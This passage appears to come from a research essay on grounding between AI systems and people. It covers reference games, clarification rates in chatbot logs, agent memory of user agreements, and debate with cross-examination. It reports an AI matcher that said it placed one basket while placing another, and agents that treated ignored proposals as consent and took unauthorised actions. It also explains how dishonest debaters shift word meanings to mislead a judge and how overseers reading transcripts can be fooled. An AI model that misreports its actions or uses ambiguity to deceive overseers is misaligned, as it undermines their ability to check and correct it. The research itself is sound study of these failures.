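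In the pairs of AIs, the matcher usually repeated the director's whole description and often ended by asking whether it had the right basket, while human matchers wrote "done" or "got it". In some cases the director answered the question appropriately and the matcher still chose the wrong basket. These confirmations came at every turn, whether or not there was any doubt, so the director couldn't use them to tell which baskets the matcher was likely to get wrong. Repeating a description is also weak evidence of understanding, for the reasons given earlier. A useful question would have named the two baskets most easily confused and asked how they differed.

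The AI's instructions explain some of this. They told the director to encourage the matcher to confirm each placement, and they suggested phrases for the matcher to use when unsure. They also stated that the feedback from earlier rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", when only the order had changed. Taken literally, that statement was a good reason to describe every basket from scratch.

### What reasoning changes

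Zeng and colleagues ran the full design with only one model, GPT-5.2. They switched off its built-in reasoning so that it would reply at the pace of a conversation, but still prompted it to write its plan in a hidden field before each message. GPT-5.2 was the newest leading model when they chose it, but companies have since released more capable ones, and these figures are weak evidence of how those would do.

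The team also ran follow-up tests with pairs of AIs, once or twice per condition. One wrong basket lowers the score by 8.3 points, so a single mistake noticeably changes these results.

| Follow-up condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler prompt, no reasoning | 100% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
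| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

The simpler prompt dropped the rules about how to communicate and the instruction to plan, and accuracy still fell. Zeng and colleagues don't mention removing the line about different baskets. With reasoning switched on, accuracy no longer declined steadily, and each setting reached 100% in a late round. They see no evidence of common ground in these results because accuracy didn't rise steadily. That seems a harsh test for a pair that starts with at most one basket wrong. Their conclusion that GPT-5.2 showed "no hint of any ability" to build common ground is better supported for efficiency, since the reasoning pairs still wrote more than 1,100 words a round and didn't consistently use fewer words over time. The study didn't pair a reasoning model with a person, so it is unclear whether reasoning would also prevent the steep fall when an AI directs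 a human.

Pairing different models lowered scores more. GPT-5.2 paired with Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% whichever model directed. Paired with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it scored between 8% and 63%. These results again come from only one or two runs each, but they suggest that a description that works for one model may fail for another.

### AI pairs that agree with each other but not with people

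Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found a different result for pairs of AIs in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Over 50 rounds, partners took turns describing one of 10 tangrams, each of which came up five times. The matcher read one description and chose a tangram without any conversation, and both partners then saw whether the choice was right. The AI was GPT-5 with low reasoning.

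Human pairs went from 81% to 93% correct while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of AIs started at 56% and reached 99% by the fourth of the five blocks, while their descriptions barely changed in length (58 words, then 56). Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. The AI pairs must have learned something from the exchange, because two copies of GPT-5 that simply saw the figures alike should have done well at once.

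Several differences could explain why these AI pairs improved while Zeng and colleagues' pairs got worse. GPT-5 did some reasoning, described only one figure at a time, and received feedback after every choice instead of once per round. The follow-up runs with reasoning are consistent with this, but nobody has varied these factors one by one.

People mostly described the tangrams by analogy, for instance as an ice skater, while the AIs listed shapes and angles. To test whether this difference in style was the problem, Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told GPT-5 to use short analogies and shorten them as the game went on. Its descriptions became as short as those in human pairs, and 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% under the original prompt. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 did very well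 together with these instructions.

Jones and colleagues infer that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair rather than an individual, and that partners must interpret what they see in similar ways before they can build on each other's phrases. They didn't test that explanation directly, but the result gives some support to the worry about using a simulated overseer to test an explainer. If the company had a second copy of the agent's model read the reports and name the accounts they referred to, the copy might score 99% on reports that a human administrator gets wrong a third of the time.

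Two AIs can also score well without understanding each other. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of AIs on PhotoBook, a game in which each player sees three photographs and must work out by talking which ones the other player also has. Over three rounds, pairs of GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, close to the 16.6 scored by human pairs. The GPT-4.1 pairs used 800 words against the humans' 338 but took only 15 turns against 74, because they gave long descriptions where people went back and forth.

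Part of that score came from copying. The players often revealed their answers, and one would then adopt the other's. This works when both players happen to have the same correct answers, as they did in 56 of 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points higher in those rounds than in the others, out of a possible 6, while for people the difference was less than a tenth of a point. When Imai and colleagues told the model not to reveal its guesses, the model's gap between the two kinds of round shrank to 0.26. An overseer who sees two agents give the same answer should therefore find out whether one of them saw the other's answer before giving its own.

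### Training models to shorten their descriptions

Models don't seem to shorten their descriptions much unless someone makes them. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took examples from television scripts in which a character first mentions something at length and later refers to it briefly. They trained two small models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the long form for first mentions and the short form for later ones. They also added a special marker that the model produces before mentioning something again, so that it treats first and later mentions differently.

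Hua and colleagues also tested the models in a game without pictures, in which the speaker describes a household object without naming it. This rules out trouble interpreting images as an explanation. Over six repetitions, the trained models' descriptions became shorter, by 26% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, while untrained models' descriptions often became longer. Human speakers still did much better, ending with descriptions of about 17 characters, compared with Gemma's 31. The listener was another AI, GPT-4o-mini, chosen because it performed about as well as people in a pilot study. Given the results of Jones and colleagues, these findings should be confirmed with human listeners.

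Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tested their speaker model on people. To train it, they had it play simulated games with a listener model, using four images. The speaker produced four candidate descriptions of each image and was trained to prefer the shortest one that led the listener to the right image over descriptions that were longer or led to a wrong image.

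When the trained model played with human listeners, its messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs and 29% shorter over one with tangrams, while the listeners succeeded more often. Listeners also responded faster than they did to models that hadn't learned to shorten their messages. The training had to reward both success and brevity. A model rewarded only for success made its messages slightly longer over the game, and one rewarded only for brevity communicated less successfully.

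These results suggest that language models can form conventions with people. However, Vaduguru and colleagues tested the model only as speaker, and four images leave much less room for confusion than Zeng's baskets. Their method also depends on knowing which image the listener should have picked. An administrator who reads "I removed the unused accounts" and types "OK" gives the developer no comparable information to learn from. If her approval rewarded only brevity, it could make the agent's reports less clear.

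All these games also leave out the harder half of her problem, because they test whether two parties share a referent, not whether they share a concept. A pair could agree that "scary rodent" refers to the basket in slot three and still disagree about whether the phrase describes another basket.

### Overhearers understand less

In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark added a third person to the tangram task. While a director and a matcher worked through the same 12 figures over several trials, an overhearer listened and tried to arrange a set of cards in the same order. Overhearers made more errors than matchers, even though they heard the same words. The overhearer had to rely on descriptions that satisfied the matcher, who could ask a question or propose a better phrase whenever a description was unclear to her.

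An overseer who only reads transcripts is in the overhearer's position. The agent and its user, or two agents, stop explaining once they understand each other well enough for their own purposes, but the overseer's purposes may require a more exact understanding. Their later phrases also depend on earlier ones. "The one we worked hard on last time" identifies a basket only for someone who knows which one caused the trouble. The overseer can go back over a transcript more easily than a listener can go back over a tape. Rereading should help with phrases whose origin is in the transcript, but not when she would understand a phrase differently from the original listener, because she can't ask what it means.

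Handing the transcripts to an AI monitor may not solve this. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) describes a test in which vision-language models, including GPT-4o, read transcripts of human pairs and tried to match the same pictures. None of the models improved consistently as they read more rounds by the same pair. According to Zeng and colleagues, the models were also far less accurate than Schober and Clark's human overhearers, who improved over time. A newer model might well do better, but it still couldn't ask the speakers what they meant.

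A transcript can also differ from what the participants did. In one round played by two AIs, the correct basket was a picnic basket with an open lid, but the director described a squat, dark oval basket with a pale band. The matcher replied that it had placed the oval basket, but it had actually placed the picnic basket. Someone reading only the chat would conclude that the two had agreed on the oval basket, and only the record of the matcher's moves shows otherwise.

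## Clarification and repair in logs of chats with AI assistants

In the picture-matching games, the researcher knew which basket the speaker meant. Researchers don't know what users meant in ordinary conversations with AI assistants, but they can use logs of many thousands of these conversations to count how often either side asks what the other meant and how often users have to correct the assistant. The logs mostly concern the point when a user gives an instruction and the assistant has to interpret it, which comes before the agent's report. A question at that point could settle what "unused" means before any account is deleted.

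Suppose the administrator writes "Delete the unused accounts before Friday's licence count." In one version of the exchange, the agent guesses that "unused" means no login for 90 days, deletes 212 accounts, and replies that it has removed the unused accounts. On Monday the auditor can't log in, the administrator writes that she meant accounts nobody had ever logged in to, and the agent restores 171 of the deleted accounts.

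In the other version, the agent notices that the word could refer to two sets of accounts. It replies that nobody has ever logged in to 41 accounts, that another 171 have been idle for 90 days, including the auditor's, and asks whether to delete only the 41. She answers "Yes, only those." She has to write only one short reply, and the question works because it names an account that would be deleted under one reading and kept under the other.

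### Labelling the turns

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) sorts the turns in logged chats with AI assistants into "grounding acts". These fall into three groups, according to whether the speaker seems to have understood, is trying to prevent a misunderstanding, or is dealing with one that has already happened.

| Group | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
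| Advancing | Next turn | The agent deletes the accounts and reports back |
| Advancing | Acknowledge | "Understood, you want the unused accounts deleted" |
| Advancing | Follow up | "Can you also list who owned them?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarify | "Only the 41 that nobody ever logged in to?" |
| Disambiguating | Overrespond | The agent adds a retention policy and a script that she didn't ask for |
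| Addressing | Repair | "I meant the ones nobody ever logged in to" |
| Addressing | Reformulate | She gives the same instruction again in other words |
| Addressing | Restart | She opens a new session within 30 minutes and tries again |

Overresponding belongs with clarifying because an assistant can cover several possible wishes at once instead of asking which one the user has.

The labeled conversations are in English and come from three datasets. About 55,000 are from WildChat, whose users let researchers keep their chats in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Another 13,100 are from Bing Chat, a commercial service built on OpenAI's models. The last 490 are from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant.

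GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 30 conversations (108 messages) by hand. The model's average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75. Its score for clarifications was 0.67, based on only seven examples. The researchers had also often disagreed at first about whether a message was a clarification or a follow-up. Differences of a few percentage points in how often people or assistants clarify are therefore rough estimates.

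### Who asks, and how often

| Share of turns | Chatbot users | Chatbots | Users with a human assistant | Human assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Repair | 18% | – | 3% | – |
| Reformulate | 5% | – | 4% | – |
| Overrespond | 0% | 45% | – | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that people ask chatbots for clarification three times as often as chatbots ask people. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ asked no more often than the chatbots did. There was a larger difference in how often users had to fix something. Repairs and reformulations together made up about 23% of users' turns with chatbots and 7% with human assistants. (The chatbot figures for repairs, 18%, and reformulations, 5%, may be swapped, because Shaikh and colleagues also report that restarts, at 10.7% of sessions, outnumber repairs. This wouldn't change the total.) They warn that direct comparison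 is difficult because people brought different tasks to the three services.

Chatbots rarely asked follow-up questions either. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots did, compared with 1.7 times as many when the assistant was human. The chatbots did acknowledge instructions freely, often by repeating part of them, but the basket game showed that such confirmations can do little to prevent errors.

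Trouble early in a conversation predicted more trouble later. In WildChat, 12% of first turns were addressing acts, and after those, the chance that the next turn was also one rose to 30%. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Successful turns also followed one another more often than expected by chance. A vague request, a task beyond the model's abilities or a fussy user would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that an early misunderstanding causes later ones.

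An earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), compares models and people more fairly. It used 300 conversations in which one person, the expert, taught English, provided emotional support or solicited donations. At each of the expert's turns, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages and the model in 0.6%. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages and the model in none.

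They blame part of the gap on preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that raters like. A rater who sees one answer at a time may well prefer a complete reply over a question. Their figures for one model, Mistral, are mixed. In the emotional-support conversations, the preference-trained version asked follow-up questions in 16% of messages instead of 20%, but acknowledged more often. When it did any of the three also matched the human experts' choices less well. GPT-3.5 matched people poorly too when prompted to ask more. It asked follow-up questions in 42% of messages, well above the human 28%, and its few clarification requests came where people hadn't made any.

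Purver, Ginzburg and Healey (2001), in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, searched about 150,000 words of transcribed British speech for clarification requests. These made up just under 4% of sentences in everyday conversation, and just under 3% with settings such as lessons and business meetings included. One person did all the labelling. The chatbots ask for clarification less often than this for the amount they say, because their 2% is a share of messages, which are much longer than spoken sentences.

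The kinds of request differ too. In the transcripts, about 35% of requests checked which words the speaker had said, a problem that hardly arises in typed chat. Only about 15%, or roughly six in every thousand everyday sentences, asked what a word or phrase referred to or meant. In one example, a listener hears "spunyarn" (a kind of tarred rope), repeats it, gets a "yes" and has to add "What's spunyarn?" A model that asked as often as people do would still seldom ask the question the administrator needed.

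### What a log leaves out

If the auditor had no reason to log in until next year, the first version of the exchange would end with the agent's report. Anyone labelling the log would see an instruction followed by the expected next turn, as if the two had understood each other. These counts include a misunderstanding only if somebody notices it and says so in the chat. If someone notices but gives up, the log contains no repair, and if they start again on another service, the log doesn't show the restart.

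Visible repairs are also hard to interpret. "I meant JavaScript, not Python" may correct a misreading, supply something the user forgot to mention, or disguise a change of mind. The labeller sees only the words, which fit more than one account of what each party had in mind. Repair rates are good evidence of how much visible work users do to get what they want, but they could greatly underestimate how often the two parties mean different things.

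### A benchmark for knowing when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues also wanted to test whether a model asks at the right moments. They first trained a forecaster, a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from a user's message alone what that user would do next. It was only modestly better than chance, correctly ranking a message that led to a particular kind of act above one that didn't about 61% of the time. They then kept the messages for which its prediction was both confident and correct. After some filtering, these formed Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat in four categories of roughly equal size.

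- *Advancing*: the user will probably want to build on the answer, as with a request to name a technical blog. The model should ask a follow-up question.
- *Addressing*: the user will probably have to correct the model. Some of these requests are badly underspecified, such as "I need to remove a heart". The model should ask for clarification.
- *Disambiguating*: the request makes sense but leaves out context, as in "What causes tailbone pain?" Here too the model should ask for clarification.
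- *No grounding*: the request is complete, such as converting one data type to another in the programming language Rust. The model should answer and ask nothing.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, and the best reached 27%. Choosing among the three responses at random would score 33%, and never asking anything would score 24%. The models got 96% of the complete requests right and 2% of the rest, so in effect they always answered.

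In the intervention, the forecaster processed each request first and, where it predicted trouble or a follow-up, added an instruction to ask the matching kind of question. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54%, twice the best score without help. A separate forecaster, trained on a different portion of the data, selected the test requests, but both learned from the same labels on the same logs, so some of the gain may come from tendencies they share. The score also measures only whether the model asked the expected kind of question. One of the addressing requests is for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. The model probably lacks recent information, a problem the user can't fix by clarifying the request. A person with a sore tailbone might well prefer a list of common causes to a question.

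### When a question is worth its cost

The tailbone example is a matter of weighing costs. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If restoring wrongly deleted accounts takes the administrator 20 minutes and answering a question takes her half a minute, the agent should ask whenever there is more than a 2.5% chance that it has misread her. If it is choosing a font that she can change in ten seconds, answering a question would take her longer than correcting a wrong choice. For an agent that works overnight, *c* also includes the hours it may spend waiting for her answer.

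The agent has to estimate *p*, and an agent that thinks of only one reading will put it near zero. Models seem to have some of the necessary ability. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, where the answer depends on the film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged a clear majority of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, no model requested clarification on more than about 5% of them, and the models did so even less often when Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages.

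The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many of the models also flagged clear questions as ambiguous, and the instructions for the answering task were to answer directly. The models were fairly old, from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

Somewhat newer models ask more questions when they work as agents, though how many they ask varies by model. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 office-task sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. GPT-5.2's questions tended to be specific, such as whether to use the first quarter of the financial or the calendar year, while Claude's were broader. Most first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the task, and later or repeated questions helped less. On programming tasks with ambiguous requirements, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions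 than the task required. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions did not address the ambiguities that mattered. Letting models reason before answering improved their code but did not make them ask more questions.

Frequent questions can waste the user's time in other ways. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) lists common failures, including asking again after the user has answered, asking the user for the final answer, and reciting every possible meaning before asking the question. As a remedy, the paper tests adding a sample dialogue to the prompt. In the dialogue, the assistant asks which city's City-County Building the user means, waits for the reply and then answers.

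### What users do after answering a question

A clarifying question can have another drawback that the formula leaves out. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Each task had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a personal preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's plan, while the others got a plan straight away.

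Each participant saw three plans that the researchers had prepared in advance. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke exactly one but matched any preference the participant had stated. For example, a plan might let someone install the lock alone, as they wished, but break a requirement by having it delivered in two weeks. Participants could catch every error by comparing the plan with the list of requirements on the same screen.

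| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| "Understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reading each plan | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted correct plans unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed plans unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show whether questions improve the assistant's answers. Participants rated the plans about equally useful in both groups. The questions did seem to help the plans suit people's tastes, since those who had answered them asked for preference-based changes to 11% of plans instead of 19%. That probably explains some of the extra acceptance, but those participants also felt better understood, read faster and let more errors through, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

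The effect was concentrated in the parts the assistant had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a plan whose error was in one of those parts, compared with 43% when it was in the part nobody had discussed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange itself may make a topic feel settled, or that people may look less closely at text that reflects their own choice, but they can't separate the two explanations. The plans had no consequences for the participants, so people with more at stake might check more carefully.

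A good question about one thing may falsely reassure the administrator about another. After telling the agent to delete only the 41 accounts, she may not check whether any of them belongs to someone who starts work on Monday. Asking her to compare the agent's list with the list of new starters before it deletes anything would draw her attention to that possibility, which the first question didn't cover.

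### Agreements in an agent's memory

The agent also has to remember what the user agreed to. Many agents compress past conversations into short notes and retrieve a few of them when a new request comes in. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this process preserves the difference between an accepted proposal and an ignored one.

In one of their 160 scenarios, the assistant says that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user tells it to make that the default. In another, she ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites her to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept the invitation in the first case and check with her in the second. It scores a point only if it gets both right, so an assistant that always acts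 or always asks scores nothing.

No combination of four memory systems and four lightweight models, including GPT-5.4-mini, got more than 23% of these pairs right. Even when given the entire conversation history, the models scored between 3% and 14%. The same memory systems can do well on ordinary memory tests. One scored 75% at keeping up with a user's changing preferences but 23% here.

Some errors arose when the memory system wrote its notes. In one case, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when her passport expired. The memory system recorded that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought an author-narrated audiobook without asking. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed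 information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. Models also overlooked limits on what a user had agreed to. One user accepted video "for calls with Leah only", but three of the four models also set up video for a call with her editor, even though they had the full history.

An overseer who inspects such a memory could be misled along with the agent. If the agent once proposed that "unused" mean 90 days without a login, and the administrator replied with a question about licences, the note may wrongly attribute that definition to her. She could discover the mistake only by checking the original conversation.

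Chen and colleagues' remedy is a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, what limits the user set and which words show this. Before the agent takes a consequential action, fixed rules check it against the ledger, and a second check consults the original dialogue. With the full history available, the method raised the share of correct pairs from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 13% to 49% for Qwen3.8-Flash. With one of the memory systems, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8% for Qwen.

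Acceptance was also clearer in the test conversations than it usually is. Among 395 proposals by assistants in WildChat, users explicitly accepted 9%, including those they accepted with limits, and ignored 24%. The most common response, at 41%, was to carry on with the proposed activity without saying yes. For example, an assistant offers to register someone for in-person sessions from now on, and she replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." By Clark and Schaefer's account, that reply is evidence that she understood the offer and accepts it for today. The log doesn't show whether she also agreed to a standing arrangement, but an agent that insisted on an explicit answer would have to repeat roughly two-thirds of its proposals.

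## Cross-examination of ambiguous claims in debates before a judge

The misunderstandings described so far were honest, but an explainer can also use an ambiguous word deliberately to mislead. A team at OpenAI ran into this in 2019 while testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than either decides who is right. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity and how the team devised a form of cross-examination to stop them.

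### Two experts and a lay judge

If you pay a physicist according to how good her answers look to a layperson, you reward lazy and wrong answers that sound convincing. Developers who train a model on human ratings create the same incentive. Debate adds a second expert who gains by exposing the first one's mistakes.

In the experiments, people stood in for the AI systems. One debater was honest and defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because they were looking for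 a format that gives honesty a systematic advantage rather than a slight edge.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The debates failed with judges hired through an online marketplace, who tended to rush, and also with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, steered the discussion away from their weak points and repeated their most persuasive argument in new words. The judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

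In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the result would still hold if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked in reply what "varying" meant, and added a new question. A request for clarification in ordinary conversation begins to clear up a misunderstanding, but here the debater was stalling, although a judge reading the transcript could easily have mistaken this for real confusion.

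The team then tried a stricter format. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims, with a limit of 250 characters, or about 40 words. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other either concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. After a few rounds, the dispute should be narrow enough for a layperson to settle, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge only has to understand that last claim well enough to decide it, which is a much easier grounding criterion to meet than understanding the physics.

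But the narrowing made ambiguity worse. Each round dropped some of the context that showed what a phrase meant, and 40 words were rarely enough to restore it.

### One claim with two readings

Suppose the administrator is the judge, and a debater defends the agent's clean-up like this:

1. The agent removed only unused accounts.
2. Removing unused accounts locks out nobody who uses the database.
3. So the agent locked out nobody who uses the database.

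If "unused" means no login for 90 days, the first claim is true and the second is false, because of the auditor. If it means nobody ever logged in, the second is true and the first is false. Neither reading makes both claims true, but the debater can answer an attack on the first claim by saying that "unused" means 90 days, and an attack on the second by saying that it means never.

A dishonest debater can argue for *Y* by claiming that *X* is true and that *X* implies *Y*, where *X* is ambiguous. One reading of *X* is true but does not imply *Y*, and the other implies *Y* but is false. The judge can't rule against every debater who is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too. The honest debater can ask for a definition or explain to the judge how the meaning has shifted, but both take up space, and the explanation is hard to follow. Barnes and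 colleagues found that these responses didn't work reliably.

A debate about prime numbers illustrates the problem. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. One supporting claim is that there are five up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To defend that, the debater splits the range in two and claims that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Whether these claims are true depends on whether "between" includes the end points.

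| Meaning of "between" | "Three between 0 and 5" | "Two between 5 and 10" | Do the ranges count each prime once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends included | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | No, 5 counts twice |
| Only the upper end included | True (2, 3, 5) | False (7) | Yes |
| Only the lower end included | False (2, 3) | True (5, 7) | Yes |
| Neither end included | False (2, 3) | False (7) | No, 5 is missing |

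Every row contains a mistake, but a debater who never says which row applies can defend each part of the argument with whichever row makes that part true.

The ambiguity in the floating-ice puzzles was harder to sort out than the four meanings of "between". In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. But a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with its air bubble, its displacement therefore doesn't change. If it means only the ice, more ice does end up below the waterline, but it fills space that the air occupied before, so the water doesn't rise. The debater used the ice-only meaning to argue that the displacement increases and the ice-and-air meaning to argue that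 the water spills over.

"Displacement" can also refer to the air that the iceberg pushes aside. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the force with which the ice presses down, which is slightly less because air buoys the ice up. Whether a sentence about the iceberg is true can depend on which meaning the debater uses. A judge who has never needed to distinguish these meanings will hardly notice when a debater switches between them.

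### Questioning copies that can't confer

In cross-examination, the opponent questions a copy of the debater from the moment just after it made the claim. This is easy with a language model, because software can run the model again on the transcript up to that point. The copy has no access to what came later and can't communicate with other copies. Each question and each answer is limited to 200 characters. The opponent can ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to quote to the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so only the part the opponent quotes takes up any of the judge's ten minutes.

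In the prime-number debate, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. This definition is in the second row of the table, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10. If the copy had included both ends, the honest debater would have accepted both counts and objected that they can't simply be added.

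The method works because the copy doesn't know which claim the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that would help. If it commits to one meaning, it exposes whichever claim is false under that meaning, and if it varies its answers, it is likely to contradict itself. If each of ten copies picked one of two meanings by tossing a coin, the chance that they would all agree is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

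In the iceberg debate, the honest debater likewise asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air below the waterline or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater replies that more ice under water doesn't mean more water pushed aside in total. If the copy says both, the honest debater replies that the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusal to the judge, because a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later.

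Ordinary requests for clarification lack this protection. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could ask either debater for clarification between rounds. But the debater who answers has read the whole exchange and can pick the meaning that suits it best.

An overseer could question copies even without a debate. The administrator could start several copies of the agent from the moment after it wrote its report and ask each whether "unused" covers an account with a single login two years ago. But she would have to think of that question herself. In a debate, an expert opponent looks for the weak point, which matters as much as being able to question copies.

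Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figures for it. They describe as "hand-wavy" their own argument that it would also work for concepts too complicated to pin down with a single question, and they suspect that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. (Some later papers use the name for something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a cross-examiner doesn't ask what anything means but either accepts each of the opponent's claims or stops the debate to dispute one.)

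### From PSPACE to NEXP

Computer scientists measure the power of a debate format by the hardest problems it can settle before a judge who can do only quick checks. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, showed that perfect debaters can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems, given enough time, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Debate alone can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could determine who would win by trying every possible move, using only about as much memory as the transcript takes up.

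Suppose a debater gives a false result for a computation of a million steps. The opponent asks for the state of the computer halfway through. If that state is wrong, the first half contains a mistake; otherwise, the second half does. Repeating this twenty times narrows the mistake to a single step, which the judge can check. But if the state is too large to write out in full in the transcript, the debater can give only a rough description that fits an enormous number of states. The debater can then mean one state when defending the first half and another when defending the second, as with "unused".

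Cross-examination lets the opponent ask copies of the debater from the start of the debate for one bit (0 or 1) of the state at one step. The copies don't know which half of the computation is in dispute. Their answers contradict one another unless they all fit one fixed sequence of states. In effect, the debater has to commit to every detail of the computation, even though nobody writes it out and the judge reads only a few bits.

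According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP. In this class, every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof's length may double with each symbol added to the question. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger. Cross-examination therefore lets a judge rule on claims about something far too large for the debaters to describe to her.

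The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the honest debater can predict what the other side's copies will say, since both debaters are copies of one model. A commenter on the write-up objected that two copies given different jobs would spend their effort on different things, so neither would know what the other had worked out. Someone replied that the debaters could share an internal state as well as weights, but conceded that such details were quite uncertain.

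Training might not converge either. The rules reward a debater for surprising its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, even though the opponent is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose if they choose different moves. They think the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

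### Testing the idea with people

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team looked for rules that would create similar incentives. In one version, if a debater gets an unexpected answer about an earlier claim, the pair go back to that claim, the opponent confirms what it meant, and they replay the debate from there. This works only if both debaters act in good faith, because one who was losing could keep going back forever.

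The other version, which the researchers hadn't tried, uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate and write notes about what they mean. If Ann thinks that Ben has changed the meaning of a word, she can challenge him. Ben then says what the word means, and so does his partner, who comes back and sees only the notes and the debate up to the point where Ben used it. Ann's partner then sees the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Ben's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Ann's team, because it suggests that Ben's answer depended on what happened later.

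Readers soon found problems with this. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of persuading the judge should issue a challenge, even if nobody has cheated. The two answers may also differ only in style, as when one says "dog" and the other "canine".

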